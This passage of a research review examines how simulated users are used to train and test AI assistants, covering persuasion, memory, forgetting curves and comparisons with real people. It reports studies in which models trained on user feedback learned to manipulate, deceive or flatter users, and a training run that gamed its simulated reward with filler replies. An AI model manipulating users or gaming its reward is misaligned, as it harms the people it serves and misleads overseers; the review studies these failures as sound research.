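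In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to deceive less. They tracked a simulated listener's beliefs after every message and measured how far those beliefs were from the truth. Rewarding a model for keeping that gap small cut deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-trained models. Their formal model of the listener is deliberately naive and takes nearly every statement as true. A simulation with that listener therefore leaves out how a real buyer who had caught one lie would discount the next statement.

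Simulated users are now also commonly used to train assistants that have nothing to do with persuasion. *UserRL* (2025) provides eight training environments with simulated users and reports that skills learned there carried over to real users in some evaluations. *MIMESIS* (Wu et al., 2026) trains a user simulator on human conversations and on people's own explanations of why they sent each message, then has other systems practice with it.

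In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user from the logs of a short-video platform and used it to train a recommender. During training, the recommender proposed several items for the same user history and the simulator predicted a rating for each one separately, so the recommender couldn't learn that an item now could make later items more welcome. Li and colleagues ran a ten-turn loop only as a test after training. The recommender collected more reward than its competitors in that test, but the rewards came from the simulator that had trained it. Li and colleagues state that the test doesn't measure real long-term satisfaction and that the simulator's errors may compound from turn to turn.

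*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) has the most sessions of these designs. Each simulated user works through 20 problems with an assistant, one per session, with at most ten turns in each. The assistant keeps notes between sessions, and training rewards it for notes that capture what the user wants. The researchers assign each user three preferences at the outset about how the assistant should behave, such as wanting short answers with the key points at the end. The assistant's task is to discover these preferences, and it could not change them even by manipulating the user.

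| Work | Turns | Sessions | Simulated calendar time | What carries over | Can the AI change the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 1 | None | The conversation | It can sway a single decision |
| Wei and colleagues | 3 | 1 | None | The conversation | Yes, the juror's belief |
| Li and colleagues, test after training | 10 | Not divided | Not specified | A list of items and reactions | Yes, by adding to the list |
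| Spiral-Bench | 20 | 1 | None | The conversation | Within an assigned role |
| *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* | 100 | 1 | None | The user's belief | Yes, by Bayes' rule |
| Lucherini and colleagues, example run | 100 steps | Not divided | Not specified | The user's tastes | Yes, if the researcher turns drift on |
| Mehri and colleagues | Up to 10 per session | 20 | Not specified | The assistant's notes | No |

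The simulated users whose beliefs or tastes can change are each simulated in one unbroken run, while the one who returns for 20 sessions has fixed preferences. None of these designs includes a gap of days in which an induced change could fade. A direct test of the theory would also need to train the same assistant at several horizons on a user who forgets, and none of these experiments does that.

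*ChatThero* (2025) comes closer to the problem. It describes a chatbot for people recovering from addiction, which its developers tested over several sessions with social stress in between. They concluded that such systems need training signals that reflect long-term goals as well as progress within a session. They propose environments in which relapse is part of the user's state and outside events involve friends, workload and trouble at home.

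### Manipulation in a short episode as an existence proof

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their settings are unrealistic, but say they set out to show that harmful behavior can emerge in plausible situations, leaving open how often it would happen in the world. A single clear case is enough to show that, even if its timescale is unrealistic.

For feedback that companies collect quickly, this is a strong defense. A customer who gives a thumbs-up to a booking confirmation does so well before arriving at the airport, so a two-turn simulation gets the timing about right. The 2% result also makes the simulation's realism less critical, because the simulated ratings have to resemble those of only a few real people. Williams and colleagues also cite some human evidence from a study by Wen and colleagues, published the same year, in which language models trained on human feedback learned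 to mislead the people evaluating them.

The defense weakens as the reward comes later. Suppose a company rewarded its booking assistant only if the customer was still satisfied a month after the conversation. The assistant would then earn nothing for a false confirmation, because the customer would have been turned away at the gate. Flattery could also stop earning rewards if compliments that win high ratings in the first week bore people by the sixth. A training run that uses a new simulated user for every conversation can't reproduce this effect, because every user is hearing the compliments for the first time. Manipulation in a short episode is therefore evidence about a real product to the extent that the tactic would still work when the company collects its reward.

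An existence proof also shows only that the kind of manipulation in the experiment can arise. A model can lie about a booking in one message, but one-turn training cannot produce slower kinds of manipulation that develop over more turns. The experiment shows that the model tends to manipulate, but researchers have to measure in people whether the manipulation works.

### Whether rankings survive

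Researchers often use simulated users to compare systems. As the earlier example of two assistants showed, a ranking can be correct even if the sizes of the effects are wrong, but it may reverse if the effects fade at different rates.

Suppose system A has an immediate effect I_A, of which a share r_A survives, and likewise for system B. The lasting effects are then I_A × r_A and I_B × r_B. If A has the larger immediate effect, B still has the larger lasting effect whenever r_B / r_A is greater than I_A / I_B. For example, if A looks twice as manipulative as B in the short test, B has the larger lasting effect only if its effects are more than twice as durable as A's.

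Such a difference in durability is unlikely between two versions of an assistant that use the same tactic at different rates, but more likely between assistants that use different tactics. In the trial experiment, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to update were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. A conclusion that someone reasoned through could plausibly outlast one they were pressed into. If so, a ranking by belief at turn three would overrate the effect of pressing the juror.

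Habituation can reverse the ranking of two assistants even if the shifts they cause don't decay over time. Suppose one assistant shifts a preference by 10 points in the first conversation, and each later conversation adds half as much as the one before. Another shifts it by only 4 points at first, but each later conversation adds 90% as much as the one before. The first assistant's total shift is larger for six conversations, but after the seventh it is 19.8 points and the second's is 20.9. In the long run, the totals approach 20 and 40 points.

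Experiments on live products can partly check simulated results. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, by Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, uses 16 such experiments. For 43 pairs of chatbot strategies from these experiments, it compares the simulated difference within each pair with the real difference in how many users returned within seven days.

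| Pairs compared | Same direction in simulation and in life |
|---|---|
| All 43 | 28 (65%) |
| The 32 with a statistically significant difference in simulation | 23 (72%) |
| The 14 with a significant difference in both | 12 (86%) |

The first figure is not clearly better than a coin toss. The last is impressive, but it applies only when the live experiment's result is significant, which nobody can know in advance, so the middle figure is the best guide for someone who has only the simulation. Zhu and colleagues say that their predictions can rank strategies but can't show how much they differ. The test also stops at seven days, and returning to a chatbot is different from changing a preference. *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar check for online shopping, with linked histories that average about ten sessions per shopper, but it compares only one pair of recommendation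 policies with a live test.

Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to time. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with the paper's own simulated users despite a poor result on Spiral-Bench, and concluded that the model was susceptible to the character Spiral-Bench uses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the same chatbot API twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. A ranking meant to predict effects over three months may therefore be out of date before that period ends.

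A simulator's rankings are more likely to be wrong when it is used for training than for testing, because training searches for whatever scores well. Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of training their chatbot and used simulated conversations to predict how many users would return. One version ranked above four others, with a predicted gain of 7 percentage points, but when the researchers read its conversations, they found that its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word.

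## How simulated users remember and how months are written into a simulation

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. *Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), a paper on using language models in computer simulations, notes that the interfaces to models such as GPT don't store past conversations, so developers put the history back into the prompt each time. For a simulated user to return after a month still half persuaded, the researcher has to save something from the earlier session and decide how the month affects it.

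### Five ways to carry a belief between sessions

| What the researcher saves | What it keeps | What it loses | An induced belief during a gap | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | Every word | Nothing, until it exceeds the model's input limit | Stays as written | Vanishes |
| A rolling summary | A few main points | Whatever the summary omits | Stays if the summary includes it | Vanishes |
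| A store of notes, searched before each reply | All the notes | The effect of any note the search misses | Returns in full whenever the search finds it | Vanishes |
| An explicit number | The strength of the preference | The reasons for it | Fades only if a rule lowers the number | Returns to its starting value |
| Changed model weights | Traces of what the model was trained on | Whatever later training overwrites | Stays unless a rule shrinks the change | Vanishes only if the researcher restores the old weights |

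A full transcript gives the simulated user a far better memory than a person has. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People repeated just under seven digits in order on average, while every model managed twenty. Telling the models to act like people with limited memories made little difference on most tasks.

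Removing memory entirely doesn't make a simulated user more realistic either. *SimGym* (2026) simulates shoppers to predict which of two shop designs will lead real customers to put more in their carts. Its shoppers predicted the direction correctly in 77% of cases when they remembered the current session, but in only 42% when they didn't. Many of those without memory repeatedly revisited the same pages.

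One compromise is to have models answer from summaries. Wang and colleagues had models write up to four short notes on what they had read, then answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, although the models didn't always forget the way people do. To study this difference more closely, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen (2026), in *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*, played 201 adults short passages about invented things, such as a fruit called the Mirelon, and questioned them immediately afterwards. Restating each fact raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding a passage about a similar object lowered it by about 5.

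Some simulators with limited memory matched both effects, but so did simulators that discarded notes at random. None came close to agreeing with people about which questions were hard. The models' mistakes were mostly failures to pick true statements, whereas people also accepted plausible false ones. For example, a real office worker might come away from a careful explanation of ten-year returns believing that shares never fall, while a simulated one is more likely to remember the explanation correctly or forget it.

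A summary also loses information when the model writes it, regardless of how much time passes afterwards. If the model rewrites the summary after every session, ten sessions in one afternoon lose as much information as ten sessions over ten months.

A searchable store avoids this loss but can become unwieldy. In *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave simulated users short-term and long-term memories, and moved an observation into long-term memory if similar ones kept recurring. Human raters mostly scored the users' conversations and posts above 4 out of 5 for believability in earlier rounds, but below 4 on every question after 15 rounds. The researchers suspect that the store had grown too large for the model to pick out what mattered.

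The Chocolate and Kale user and the ideal Bayesian both store the user's state as a number, which is easier to inspect. But in a conversation, someone has to turn that number back into an instruction, such as "you lean slightly toward shares," and the model then determines how a person with that leaning would talk.

Changing the weights means training the model on what happened. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, did this for an assistant's memory of its user, and a simulated user could be built the same way. Models trained with the best standard method they tried recalled 82% of the facts that were still valid. But no model trained with any of the standard methods ever recognized that a fact had expired, so it would treat a breakfast order as permanently true. They made memories fade by adding a rule that shrinks parts of the stored weight change according to the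 number of days elapsed. Simulated users carry a further risk, because if several personas share one set of weights, a belief that an assistant induced in one of them could spread to the others.

### One belief after thirty days

Suppose the simulated office worker rates shares at 40 out of 100 before her conversation with the assistant and at 70 afterwards. The researcher wants to resume the simulation thirty days later.

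When the simulated user's memory is a full transcript, the researcher represents a month by adding a line such as "Thirty days have passed." The prompt still contains all of the assistant's arguments, word for word. The model might write that the user has become less enthusiastic about the idea, or it might continue as if the conversation had never stopped. Either response reflects what the model has learned about how a month affects people in general. The researcher could change the line to "three hundred days" without changing anything else in the simulation.

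A store of notes can have a forgetting curve built in. *Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated the residents of a small town, ranks notes by adding three scores:

- recency, which is 0.995 to the power of the number of simulated hours since the model last retrieved the note
- importance, which the model rates from 1 to 10 when it writes the note
- relevance, which measures how close the note's meaning is to the current situation

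The system rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the stored notes and puts the highest-ranked notes into the prompt. Before rescaling, a note's recency score halves in just under six days and falls to about 0.03 after thirty days.

An empty month has no effect on the ranking of notes, even though this decay looks like forgetting. If the researcher moves the clock forward by thirty days and adds no new notes, every note's recency shrinks by the same factor. The rescaling then cancels the change, so the ranking stays the same. The month changes the ranking only if the simulator fills it with other events.

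Suppose it does, and the researcher then asks the office worker about her savings. With invented ratings for importance and relevance, three of her notes might score as follows:

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's case for shares, 30 days ago | 0 | 0.86 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Her brother's story about his losses, 7 days ago | 0.42 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.32 |
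| Breakfast, 1 hour ago | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The assistant's argument now ranks below the brother's story, which is a plausible effect of a month of ordinary life. But the argument still ranks above the note about breakfast, and if it reaches the prompt, it appears in its original words. Retrieving it also makes it count as fresh again. The number of notes that fit in the prompt depends on the model's input limit. *Generative Agents* used a 2023 version of ChatGPT with a small limit. A current model can take in far more text, so fewer old notes would be left out and the same curve would cause less forgetting.

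With an explicit number, the researcher can write a rule that shrinks the 30-point shift to 30 × e^(−d/τ) after d days, where τ sets how long the shift lasts. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh use the same form of decay for their stored weights, with five possible values of τ. If τ is 25 days, about 9 points of the shift remain after thirty days and the office worker rates shares at 49. If τ is 100 days, she rates them at 62. Without a rule, she still rates them at 70.

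This is the only one of the three simulations in which the passage of time changes the belief by itself, and the researcher sets the size of the change by choosing τ.

### Where the forgetting rates come from

A decay rate would be more convincing if someone had measured it in people. *Generative Agents* gives its rate of 0.995 only as an implementation setting. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates city travelers, uses the same kind of recency score. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested their system on 909 user histories written by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the lifespans the system learned are a language model's estimates of how long facts about people stay true.

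Other systems borrow the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured in the 1880s how quickly he forgot lists of nonsense syllables. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) starts from that curve, then strengthens a memory when the user approves of an answer based on it and weakens the memory when the user objects. This is also an assistant's memory, and a language model makes the adjustments. The original curve is based on human data, but only on one man's recall of meaningless material.

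The two human comparisons described above don't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues tested each participant in a single session of up to an hour. Leong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to longer delays or to conversation. None of this work gives a daily or weekly rate at which beliefs induced by an AI system fade in people.

A forgetting curve that is accurate for facts might still be wrong for preferences, because people often forget why they formed an opinion but keep the opinion. A simulated user whose preference exists only as a note about the assistant's arguments would lose the preference along with the arguments.

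### Putting change on a calendar

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) observes that long-running user simulation needs both consistency over time and evolving preferences. These requirements conflict, because a memory that preserves the user's identity well also preserves their old preferences. Most designers of long simulations solve this by deciding themselves when preferences change.

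*MemConflict* (2026), a test of assistants' memories, covers January 2022 to December 2025 in monthly sessions. The user's circumstances and preferences can change only in "update sessions". In *From Recall to Forgetting*, the simulator keeps a record of the user and revises it after every session, for example to show a gradual loss of interest in a favorite film director. In both cases, the simulator makes the change before the conversation reflects it.

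*E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets more of the change develop during the run. Its simulated people have a fixed background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration, but their goals, plans, interests and known facts can change. Each action can alter these and the shared world, and some consequences arrive days later. Outside events also occur, and a person learns of something only when it becomes visible to them. The simulation can therefore include the office worker's brother and her losing investment.

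Preliminary runs by Gong and colleagues showed that a calendar is not enough. When the simulated people worked directly toward goals that should take many days, they finished months-long research projects within days. They also tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when the prompt told them to consider setbacks. The researchers therefore gave them smaller tasks for each period and chose at random among several possible outcomes, good and bad. They imposed both rules from outside because the model's estimates of how long things take were unreliable.

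The finished system ran for 60 simulated days and produced fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods. Gong and colleagues state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real individuals. The system might therefore produce two believable months in which preferences change at the wrong speed.

### Six months without influence

*HorizonBench* has one of the most explicit rules for change. Its November 19, 2026 version contains 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The average history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens (short pieces of text that language models process) across roughly 160 conversations.

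The program that generates these histories first decides what the user prefers, then writes conversations to match. If u_t is the user's set of preferences at conversation t and ℓ_t is a life event, the rule is u_t = f(u_{t−1}, ℓ_t) when the event changes those preferences, and u_t = u_{t−1} otherwise. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing preferences, a figure based on a 13-week panel of 160 people. Each change affects two to five related preferences at once. After a fire and an award, for example, a restaurant owner who used to want comforting stories from her assistant might want step-by-step plans. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preference.

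This rule doesn't use the assistant's replies. If a researcher replaced them all with flattery or a sales pitch but kept the life events the same, the user would have the same preferences on day 180. In the terms used earlier, all the change is natural rather than induced. *HorizonBench* therefore simulates change over time but can't show whether an assistant influenced that change. This suits a test of assistants, because the assistant can't affect the correct answer.

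*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences, and gives each user a series of tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel. Between some tasks, a preference appears, disappears or changes. The assistant has to infer this from new dialogues and from logs of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed, mixed with irrelevant activity. This is closer to how a company might notice a change in a real customer. But here too the researchers introduce the changes between tasks, so the user's preferences change on schedule whether the assistant is pushy or restrained.

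Chen and colleagues also compare several kinds of memory for the assistant, including full histories, notes and retrieval. A better memory may help the assistant serve or manipulate the simulated user, but it doesn't make the simulated user forget like a person.

### Can a model tell that a preference has changed?

*HorizonBench* also tests whether models can infer a user's current preferences from the whole history. Each of its 4,245 questions offers five assistant replies, and the model must choose the one that suits the user now. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

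In the results published in November 2026, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the full history. On average, the models picked the outdated reply in 29.2% of their mistakes, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

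That difference is small, and most of it comes from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three language models that generated them. The rate was 38.2% for o3's histories, but 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two sets, which is about what even spreading would give. More consistently, accuracy was 2.5 to 2.9 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones in all three sets.

The 25 models are also no longer the newest. The researchers tested two more recent ones on a sample of 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference raised their scores on those conversations by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a change in preference once the user had stated it, but often failed to infer it from an event.

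This may matter for simulated users because a model playing one faces a similar problem. It is given a record of what the person wanted in March, is told that she became a parent in May, and has to write what she would want in June. If it relies on her earlier statements, she will change too little. The researcher can prevent this by putting the new preference in the prompt, but then the simulation no longer predicts the change.

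The test doesn't establish that simulated users have this fault. It asks a model to choose a reply for someone else, and a model speaking as a person may make different errors. It also involves life events, not persuasion. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* were too ready to go along with the assistant, so a model could easily adjust too little to a new job and too much to a sales pitch. An experiment on influence would need to test how simulated users respond to both life events and persuasion.

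### Preferences that appear too early

Simulated users can also express a preference before the experience that gave a real person that preference. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared simulated replays with the original sessions, in which real people worked with AI systems on apps, designs and other projects.

One person setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted the Colombian one the AI system offered. Several messages later, after problems with that voice, the person asked for a Mexican voice and slightly faster speech. The simulated user asked for both the first time the subject came up. Another person building a housing website chose its name in the third message and asked much later to publish it on a particular hosting service. The simulated user gave both the name and the hosting service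 in its first answer to a question.

Zhou and colleagues call this "front-loading". They give these cases as examples and don't report how often it happens. A likely cause is that each simulated user starts with a profile of the person's goals, requirements and preferences, which a language model writes after reading the entire finished session. The profile therefore includes whatever the person came to want by the end.

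A profile drawn from a whole conversation can include preferences that the conversation itself produced, which is a problem for research on influence. Suppose a real customer starts with no view on shares and ends up wanting them because of what the assistant said. The profile would describe someone who wants shares. The simulated customer would then ask for them at the start of the replay, and a researcher comparing the first and last answers would find no change.

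The profiles can also attribute the AI system's choices to the user. In another session, a person asked for speech software that would run on an ordinary processor. The AI system picked two specific programs, and the profile then listed both as the person's requirements. Zhou and colleagues also describe profiles that record annoyance with one AI system as a permanent trait, so the simulated user remains dissatisfied with a different system that does good work. In each case, the profile records something that arose during the interaction as if it were already true of the user beforehand.

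This fault is harder to detect when only some conversations have it. Zhou and colleagues made simulated users state their requirements early, then tested whether various measures could tell the altered sets of conversations from normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best measure scored 0.96 when every conversation had the fault, but only 0.56 when a tenth did.

A researcher could avoid the problem by building the profile only from what the person said at the beginning of the real session. The simulated user would then have to develop any later preferences in response to the assistant, and the researcher could compare them with the preferences the person expressed later in the session.

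## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

A simulated user with a realistic memory can still respond to an argument in a way that few people would. Researchers test for this by giving people and simulated users the same material and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons stop when the message or conversation ends. A few cover weeks, months or years, but they don't track changes caused by an AI system.

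### One message

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes replies with a delta symbol. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers asked eight language models to play the poster and say whether each reply had changed their view.

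The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Half of these replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, meaning it was right about 59% of the time. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079 and was right about 54% of the time.

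This is poor, but a human stranger given the same two texts might not do much better, since the models had no information about the poster beyond the post. Some "unsuccessful" replies may also have persuaded the poster later in the thread, because only deltas given directly to the first reply counted.

How often the models reported a changed view is more worrying. The study's error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so in about 80% of cases and GLM-4.7 in about a third, compared with 50% for the real posters. When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was prompted to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, it predicted a change in only about 20% of cases and was no more accurate. All eight models predicted fewer changes as observers. Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to agree with it, as chatbots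 often do with users. People tend to err in the other direction, thinking that persuasion works better on others than on themselves.

Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models, and both were harder to persuade when the original post was longer or more categorical. But people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models were more often persuaded by replies that shared more of the post's vocabulary. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on the models. Wording such as "we" and "our" made the models less likely to change their view but had no clear effect on people. The paper also describes the models as more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points, but this evidence is weak because the estimated effects were almost the same and the one for people narrowly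 missed statistical significance.

The simulated posters were also swayed less by emotion and more by credibility than the real ones. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of the real posters but only 24% of the simulated ones, averaged across models. Only about 1% of replies were of this kind, so this comparison is based on around sixty replies. Replies that combined logic, emotion and the writer's credibility were far more common, and persuaded 57% of the real posters and 66% of the simulated ones.

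These differences could affect an assistant trained on simulated users. If simulated users prefer replies that are close to their own words, the assistant may learn to paraphrase the user, which would probably work less well with people.

Giving a model a person's starting opinion helps it simulate that person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. They then used six models to simulate the participants, giving each simulation the participant's background, personality scores and starting opinion. For five of the six models, the simulated final opinions were not significantly higher or lower on average than the real ones. Individual predictions were still off by an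 average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

The doubles changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They can therefore match people's average shift without matching how much individuals change. The average shift is 2 points whether one person in ten moves 20 points and the rest don't move, or all ten move 2 points. A researcher looking for the few people whom an assistant influences strongly would find them only in the first case.

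When the models had to guess the starting opinions from background and personality, all six produced final opinions that differed significantly from the real ones. In a long simulation, each round starts from the opinion simulated in the previous round, so Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which errors build up from round to round. They infer this risk from a single round and did not measure it over several.

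A simulation can also get the pattern of reactions right and their size wrong. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus and then gave their views on government spending in five areas. Qwen3.8-27B with ordinary personas reproduced much of the pattern of which messages moved which views. Across the 20 combinations of message and spending area, the simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.85. But when the message and the spending question were on the same topic, the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.10 in people. This supports Balog and Zhai's argument that an imperfect simulator can still produce useful rankings, at least for immediate reactions.

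### One dialogue

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show when a belief changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people talk with a persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, and rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial view. Most of the analysis uses four-turn conversations about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid."

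Moore and colleagues sorted 84 of these belief histories into two groups. The 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The 40 in the other ended about 44 points closer, having moved a long way early in the conversation and then drifted partly back before it ended. The sorting method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researchers request, and the researchers acknowledge that the total amount of movement largely determined which group each person fell into. The result is good evidence that people vary widely, but weaker evidence that there are two kinds of people.

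The partial return matters for short simulations because a measurement after the first or second message would record some people near their peak. It isn't decay in the sense used here, since it happened while GPT-5 was still arguing.

Moore and colleagues compared three kinds of simulated listener. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt. The second was a language model whose prompt also described related beliefs and how they connect. The third kept those beliefs outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with a probability for each and rules for how one probability affects another.

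An example with invented numbers shows how such a network works. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that short videos reduce attention spans. She thinks the claim about social media is 70% likely to be true if they do and 20% likely if they do not. Her belief in the claim is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. If a message raises her belief about short videos to 60%, her belief in the claim rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%, even though the message did not mention the claim.

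At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into points. It identifies which beliefs each point concerns and in which direction the point pushes them, and rates how much the point relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program then raises or lowers the probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of appeal this listener responds to, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. The language model never directly sets how far the listener's belief moves, but its ratings of each point affect the result.

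| Listener | Human-likeness score, 0–100 | Average error in predicting a real person | Extra movement with a naive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 15.1 points | Not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 14.3 points | −6.9 points |
| Ordinary prompt | 64.7 | 14.5 points | +7.6 points |
| Prompt with related beliefs | 64.2 | 14.5 points | +9.8 points |

The last column comes from a check using a naive persuader, which only repeated a sentence stating that the claim was true or that it was false. This sentence moved the two prompted listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, an ordinary prompted listener stayed at about 3 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued with it, but the repeated sentence moved it from 3 to 92. The Bayesian listener moved less in response to the naive persuader than to GPT-5. No real people faced the naive persuader,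 so the researchers are assuming that it would have little effect on them, which seems reasonable because the sentence contains no argument.

The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five advanced language models, and it ranked first with one kind of prompted listener, second with the other and last with the Bayesian listener. A company that tested its chatbots' persuasiveness on a prompted listener could therefore rank them wrongly for a single conversation, even without differences in how long the effects last.

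The human-likeness scores need more caution because they come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind with their belief ratings and rated how human they seemed. The Bayesian listener scored slightly above real people, which means that it fits what GPT-5.4 rates as human, and those ratings may be wrong.

The column of prediction errors is a more direct test, comparing each simulated listener with a real person who had similar starting beliefs. The advantage nearly disappears there, with the three listeners' errors differing by less than half a point. All three had smaller errors than another real person did, but a prediction close to the average will often beat the answer of one randomly chosen individual, so this doesn't show that they are more humanlike than real people. The test covered a single claim, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a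 pilot.

They took their last measurement right after the conversation and left the question of whether the change lasts to future work. The Bayesian listener updates its beliefs only when a message arrives, so they would not change during a month without messages.

### Partial successes within a session

Language models can sometimes predict how much a real conversation will change someone's belief. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Each person rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read the conversations and the first ratings and predicted the second ones. The correlations between the predicted and actual shifts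 ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

That correlation is well above chance and much better than those of existing tools for detecting manipulation, most of which had almost no relation to how far beliefs moved. But it makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. Real beliefs shifted by an average of just under 16 points in either direction, so always predicting no change would give the same average error. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was off by 14.3 points on average, and the others did about as well as predicting no change or slightly worse. The models partly predicted who would move more, but were poor at predicting how far. They were also reading finished conversations with real people, which is easier than simulating a person and generating the replies too.

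Simulated users have succeeded more clearly in tests of the AI system's own behavior. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots act as if they were human, for instance by claiming feelings or a childhood. A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Other language models marked 13 kinds of human-like behavior in the replies, and a count of words such as "I" and "my" measured a fourteenth. For nine of the 14 kinds, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn, so a one-turn test would have missed many of them.

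The researchers then checked whether these counts match people's impressions. They prompted a chatbot to be very human-like in one version and minimally human-like in another, and confirmed the difference with their simulated test. Then 1,101 people each talked with one version for 10 to 20 minutes. Those who used the more human-like version rated its human-likeness 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the other version. They also used more human terms when asked to write about the chatbot.

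So the simulated test correctly predicted which version people would find more human. The two versions were deliberately made very different, so the result doesn't show that the test could distinguish two similar products. The simulated user also only had to draw out the chatbot's usual behavior. Real people supplied the reactions, so the simulated user didn't have to change its mind realistically. This fits the earlier point that simulated users are better suited to measuring propensity than efficacy.

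### Three months of behavior

The longest detailed record in these comparisons comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test called OmniBehavior from the activity of 200 Kuaishou users between September and November 2025. The test contains 2.12 million interactions, including watching videos, searching, shopping and talking to customer service. A language model has to predict what a user did next from their profile and history.

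The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three human annotators averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, well above the models, but they also found it hard to predict a stranger. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

One model was better at telling actions the user took from ones the user didn't take when it had the user's own history. It scored 0.67 with that history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with someone else's, where 0.5 is chance. But for 66 users with very long records, scores did not consistently improve when the researchers increased the text the models could read from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Summaries and searchable memory brought only modest gains. A long record of a person is therefore not enough to make a simulated user behave like that person.

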